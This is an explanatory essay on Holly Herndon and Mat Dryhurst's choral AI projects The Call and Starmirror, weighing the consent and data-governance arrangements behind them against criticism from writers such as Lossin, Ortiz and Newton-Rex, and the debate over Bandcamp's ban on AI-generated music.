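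The booklet credits a legal adviser but describes no data steward, preference survey, vote or intermediary. A public dataset makes most of these unnecessary because there are no restricted uses left to negotiate. But it also means each person must either let anyone use their recording or not sing at all. A visitor who would help Herndon and Dryhurst but not an unknown company cannot express that preference. In the UK survey, at least a fifth of respondents made roughly that distinction.

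Dryhurst described singing in Starmirror as a "leap of faith", and said the work asks people whether they trust the process. The data trust was meant to make singers rely less on faith by giving them enforceable terms. Singers would also find it difficult to change their minds later. The Düsseldorf sessions ran on selected Sundays from June to October 2026. In *Starmirror Training Performance*, Kunstsammlung Nordrhein-Westfalen told visitors that they needed only an exhibition ticket and did not have to register. Unless staff took names at the door, nobody could contact those singers to ask about a new use of their voices.

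## How have critics and supporters responded?

Reviewers mostly liked The Call, though more for its sound than for its lessons in data governance. Eddy Frankel gave it four stars out of five in Time Out and heard in its title "a call to collectivise". But he compared learning about the legal side to training on GDPR, the European data protection law, and called it "painfully dry". Mutambu (2024), in *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst's Call and Response*, found the project pragmatic and imaginative, but wrote that the talk of protocols and the infinite could feel like initiation into "a cult of mystical technocrats". Dryhurst doesn't seem to mind the religious overtones. He told BCS that anyone who thinks about coordination, or "submission to something more", ends up in the realm of religion, and that religious traditions have created a lot of beauty.

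### Is the choir a fair picture of AI?

In *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst's "The Call"*, a review for the art publication e-flux, Kafka (2024) calls the choir a "smart, if loose, analogy" for AI. He had feared finding diagrams of neural networks and was relieved that the show appealed to the senses. He credits the artists with making visitors consider AI, at least briefly, as a collaborative effort instead of a tool of extraction.

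Calling the choir analogy "loose" seems right, because a chorister chooses to sing with other people, whereas most people whose work is in commercial training data never agreed to take part. The choir gives a decent idea of how a model combines contributions but a misleading one of how companies obtain them. Herndon is aware of the difference. She told Adobe Design that people who post music or videos online are already training models without thinking about it, and she called the work with the choirs "a giant public service announcement". The project's tagline was "let's find a beautiful way to make AI", which reads as a proposal rather than a description of current industry practice.

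Still, a visitor to The Call could easily leave with warm feelings about AI in general. In *Small Gestures* (2025), Debashis Sinha, a sound artist who uses machine learning himself, worries about "art-washing", in which art made with AI diverts people from necessary conversations about AI's harms. He is writing about a different community music project, and he thinks such projects are worth doing anyway. The Call is less open to this charge than most AI art, given that Frankel complained it had too much law in it.

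In *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, Harry Halpin (2025) agrees that large language models are statistical models of human language, but he describes the gathering of their training data as "surveillance and capture". He reserves "collective intelligence", Herndon's favourite phrase, for an alternative in which computers connect people's thinking instead of replacing it. His abstract doesn't mention Herndon, but his distinction reveals a problem with her use of the phrase. If today's commercial models already count as collective intelligence, she needs another name for the better kind she is trying to build.

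### Can better data redeem the technology?

R.H. Lossin respects Herndon's work but thinks it can't fix what is wrong with AI. In *Value in, garbage out* (2025), Lossin mainly attacks Refik Anadol, who makes large AI-generated animations of coral reefs and rainforests. She calls Herndon and Dryhurst's experiments "technically virtuosic" and says they help to demystify machine learning.

Lossin's objection starts from Herndon and Dryhurst's own point that training reproduces the logic of a dataset, not its contents. She infers that a model has to forget its dataset to look intelligent, because the audience sees fluent output and none of the people behind it. If so, the forgetting is part of how the technology works, and choosing better data will not prevent it. She writes that the logic of a neural network is "not a politically neutral form ready to be redeemed by morally upright data." She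 looks for a defence in "actual social relationships" outside the network.

"Forgetting" here can mean that a finished model runs without its training files, which is true of any model, including The Call's choral model. It can also mean that the public isn't told what was in those files, but that is the developers' choice, and nothing about neural networks prevents them from being open. At the Serpentine, for example, visitors could hear the choirs' own recordings and see gilded panels depicting the recording sessions. At Starmirror, they could watch people making the dataset or join in.

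One of Lossin's own examples also helps Herndon's case, because it shows that art made with a neural network can expose a dataset and have some effect. Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford's *ImageNet Roulette* (2019) let people upload selfies and see how an AI trained on ImageNet, a widely used image dataset, would classify them. Many of the categories were racist or misogynistic, and after the publicity ImageNet's collection of pictures of people went offline, though Lossin notes that developers may still be using copies.

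Displaying the data does not answer another of Lossin's arguments, which borrows the idea of hegemony from the critic Raymond Williams. In her account, a ruling order survives partly because people enjoy its culture and come to see its arrangements as common sense. A lovely, well-governed AI choir might therefore do more for the AI industry than Anadol's coral does, because it is better art. Kafka's review is some evidence for this, since he arrived expecting diagrams and left thinking of AI as "a source of something beautiful". But the argument is very hard to test. Lossin thinks Anadol's work is useful because it inadvertently reveals the industry's contradictions, while more sophisticated work is "also troubling", so it isn't clear what Herndon could make with a neural network that would meet Lossin's objection.

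A month later, Lossin's *Godlike and free?* (2025) challenged the idea that better data makes better AI. It doesn't mention Herndon but criticizes Being, a humanoid AI that the artist Rashaad Newsome trained on texts by bell hooks, Cornel West, Paulo Freire and others. Lossin found Being's replies generic, closer to a fortune cookie than to a revolutionary feminist, because scrambling and averaging radical books doesn't produce a radical book. She also argues that AI hides the low-paid workers who tag and sort its data.

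Lossin prefers *Production Line*, for which Agnieszka Kurant and John Menick asked online workers to draw one line each with a mouse. An algorithm combines the lines into a drawing, and if the drawing sells, the workers share the payment. "No one makes complex objects alone," Lossin writes, which Herndon could have said too. The two agree about sharing credit and money but disagree about whether a generative model can have any part in it.

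The Call is awkward for both Lossin and Herndon. Choirs are exactly the kind of social relationship Lossin wants to defend, and fifteen of them took part in this project to train an AI model. But people can meet and sing without training a model, so much of what is attractive about The Call did not depend on AI. The data workers Lossin discusses also have no obvious place in Herndon's choir, although if AI is aggregated human work, they belong in it as much as the singers do.

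In *Technical Rationality and the Environmental Turn*, the literary scholar Michael F. Miller (2024) discusses the video for Herndon's song "HOME", in which she sings to a camera behind a cascade of icons from leaked slides about PRISM, a US surveillance programme. Miller values Herndon for looking for openings "from within the machine". He thinks critics have no outside position from which to judge computing, because data systems help to create the world they describe. He connects her to left accelerationism, the view that the left should take over capitalism's technology and use it for other ends.

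Miller leaves Holly+ and Herndon's recent AI experiments for a longer discussion and does not assess her claims about collective ownership. His argument also weakens Lossin's position less than it might seem to, because people can still decline to build or use a particular model even if nobody can avoid computation altogether.

### Group bargaining and individual consent

Supporters of The Call's data experiment argue that contributors need institutions of their own. Matt Prewitt of RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes new forms of collective decision-making, told the Solutions Journalism Network (2024) that data coalitions, unions or cooperatives are a "vital counterweight" to the concentration of power in a data economy. Sylvie Delacroix of King's College London proposed "bottom-up data trusts" with N. D. Lawrence in 2019. In a statement published by Future Art Ecosystems, she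 says that data "defies all traditional legal and economic tools of analysis" and calls for creative proposals to govern it. Ding and colleagues argue that individual opt-ins and opt-outs leave each person to act alone and give nobody a say in how developers build a model or what it produces.

These endorsements are not independent, because Ding and colleagues ran the experiment and thank both Prewitt and Delacroix for research support. The statements explain why people wanted to try group governance but are weak evidence that it worked. The team was fairly open about this. Before the show, Serpentine's Kay Watson told the Solutions Journalism Network that they were "sort of making it up as we go along", and Ding and colleagues leave open how to manage the process for much larger groups. In the BCS interview, Dryhurst defended the approach by saying that failure is less serious with art than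 with health data, which leaves more room to experiment.

The artist Karla Ortiz starts from nearly the same premise as Herndon but reaches a different conclusion. Ortiz (2023), in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, told a US Senate subcommittee that "artificial intelligence" is a misleading term because the systems depend entirely on copyrighted work by human creators. Herndon talks about collective accomplishment, but Ortiz treats the work as the property of identifiable people and says companies used it "without consent, credit, or compensation".

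Dryhurst, by contrast, told BCS that data and models can only be made collectively, so people should regard them as "something we all own together." An illustrator with Ortiz's complaint might ask who "we all" includes, since Dryhurst seems to be offering people who drew none of her pictures a share in a model built on them. Klein pointed out to Herndon that AI companies can also use the language of shared culture to defend themselves.

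In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), the composer Ed Newton-Rex makes a strong case against the kind of opt-out Spawning built. He points out that a photographer can block AI companies from her own website but not from an advertiser's site that shows her picture. He also argues that most people never learn they can opt out. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, only 10% did. Yet in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said AI companies should have to ask permission.

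Those are different groups, and some AudioSparx members may have liked the deal. But Newton-Rex has other evidence that creators often don't know they can opt out. Many teachers on the course platform Udemy heard about its opt-out only after the deadline passed. Small sites also opt out much less often than large ones. In July 2024, the internet company Cloudflare found that 40% of the ten most visited sites on its network blocked AI bots, compared with about 3% of the top million. Newton-Rex concludes that only opt-in gives creators real control.

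The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, discusses Have I Been Trained, a tool from Spawning, which Herndon co-founded. *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* calls opt-outs "an ineffective governance mechanism" and says they let developers push costs onto others.

Dryhurst presented the opt-out service as a stopgap, telling MIT Technology Review that he hoped it would supplement legislation, or compensate for its absence, until there were clear rules. In the same article, Ortiz criticised Stability AI, not Spawning, for not going far enough. Herndon also thinks developers should ideally have asked first, so she and these critics disagree less about principle than about what to do while companies train without asking. In practice, the critics seem to have been right about opt-outs. The Oxford Institute for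 Ethics in AI's profile of Dryhurst now describes Spawning as an organisation that "attempted to build" a permissions system for the whole web, though it also credits the tools with influencing policy discussions.

No artist or lawyer seems to have published a direct reply to Herndon's case for collective ownership. Copyright would be a good starting point for one. Herndon told Adobe Design that intellectual property is an "important yet outdated structure" that sometimes protects artists but sometimes protects the largest companies and locks out smaller organisations. Dryhurst wrote in *AI Art and the Problem of Consent* that consent is vital but that he does not want to "enshrine outdated IP laws".

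Yet Serpentine could bargain for the choirs only because each singer had legal rights to hand over. If lawmakers weakened those rights, the group would have less to bargain with, just as a trade union would be weaker if its members couldn't refuse to work. Defenders of individual rights therefore have a better case than Herndon allows, but it isn't a case against acting together.

### Bandcamp's ban and the attention economy

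Herndon drew her most direct criticism in January 2026, after Bandcamp, a platform where musicians sell their work, banned music that AI had generated "wholly or in substantial part". In posts that Stereogum (2026) collected, she called the ban "a tourniquet" and predicted that the distinction between human and AI music would not last. She suggested that Bandcamp could instead flag accounts that upload "an inhuman amount of content". She saw the underlying problem as "the contemporary demand for 24/7 content from people".

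In the Adobe Design interview, Herndon said that many criticisms of generative AI are really criticisms of the contemporary internet, and of how badly creative work does in an attention economy, where everyone competes for people's time. A reader's comment under a newsletter that attacked her gives this some support by linking AI spam to platforms' business models. The reader argued that Bandcamp attracts less AI spam than Spotify because its musicians earn money from listeners who seek out their work, so nobody gains much by flooding the site with fake tracks in the hope of landing on a playlist.

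But generators make the volume of content far larger. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving more than 50,000 AI-generated tracks a day, up from 30,000 two months earlier. Ortiz's complaint also has little to do with the attention economy, because an artist whose work a company took without asking would have the same grievance if social media had never existed.

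In the newsletter *When Someone Tells You AI Music Is Inevitable*, the music journalist Grayson Haver Currin cites Deezer's figures and responds to Herndon. He argues that the line between human and AI music holds whenever someone chooses to maintain it. Musicians can refuse to use AI, listeners can refuse to hear it, and Bandcamp has now refused it as a company. He also recoils at Herndon's phrase about showing training data "as art-making itself", asking what else anyone thought a group of people singing was. This is a little unfair, because she was trying to raise the status of training data, but the choristers had also disliked the word "data".

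Currin accepts much of Herndon's account of where music comes from, but it makes him less willing to welcome AI. At a concert in an old Colorado schoolhouse, he heard a version of the fiddle tune "Billy in the Lowground" that oral tradition had turned into "Billy Lost in the Lowland" by the time it reached the Kentucky fiddler Darley Fulks. It made him think of Herndon, who grew up singing in church not very far from Kentucky. He calls such songs products of "collective human imagination" and contrasts them with machines that use the same history to make someone else richer.

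The critic Anthony Fantano, in *She Had a Bad Take*, praises Herndon for training models on her own material and being open about it, then accuses her of shielding people who do neither from criticism. He calls the output of many commercial generators "laundered plagiarism" because the companies did not license the songs they trained on. He also points out that she is part of an AI startup with millions of dollars in investment. That is a reason to read her predictions with some care, though it does not make them wrong. Dryhurst told Freethink's *How AI is changing music forever* that he sees no conflict between being excited about machine learning and being loyal to artists.

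Fantano also asks how Bandcamp would tell spam from music under Herndon's alternative, which is a fair question. Herndon asks a similar question about the ban: if someone posts a single song and a model produced it as the final step, how will anyone know what went into it?

Herndon has good reason to say that AI models are here for good, since anyone can download a capable one and run it at home. But this doesn't oblige Bandcamp to sell what they produce. Dryhurst told BCS that people need to establish "norms, manners, protocols" around AI because no technical fix will cover everything. Bandcamp's ban is a norm of this kind, and most of the public reaction to it was positive. The company imposed it without a vote, so it isn't a good example of collective governance, but it gives musicians and listeners who want to avoid AI music somewhere to go.
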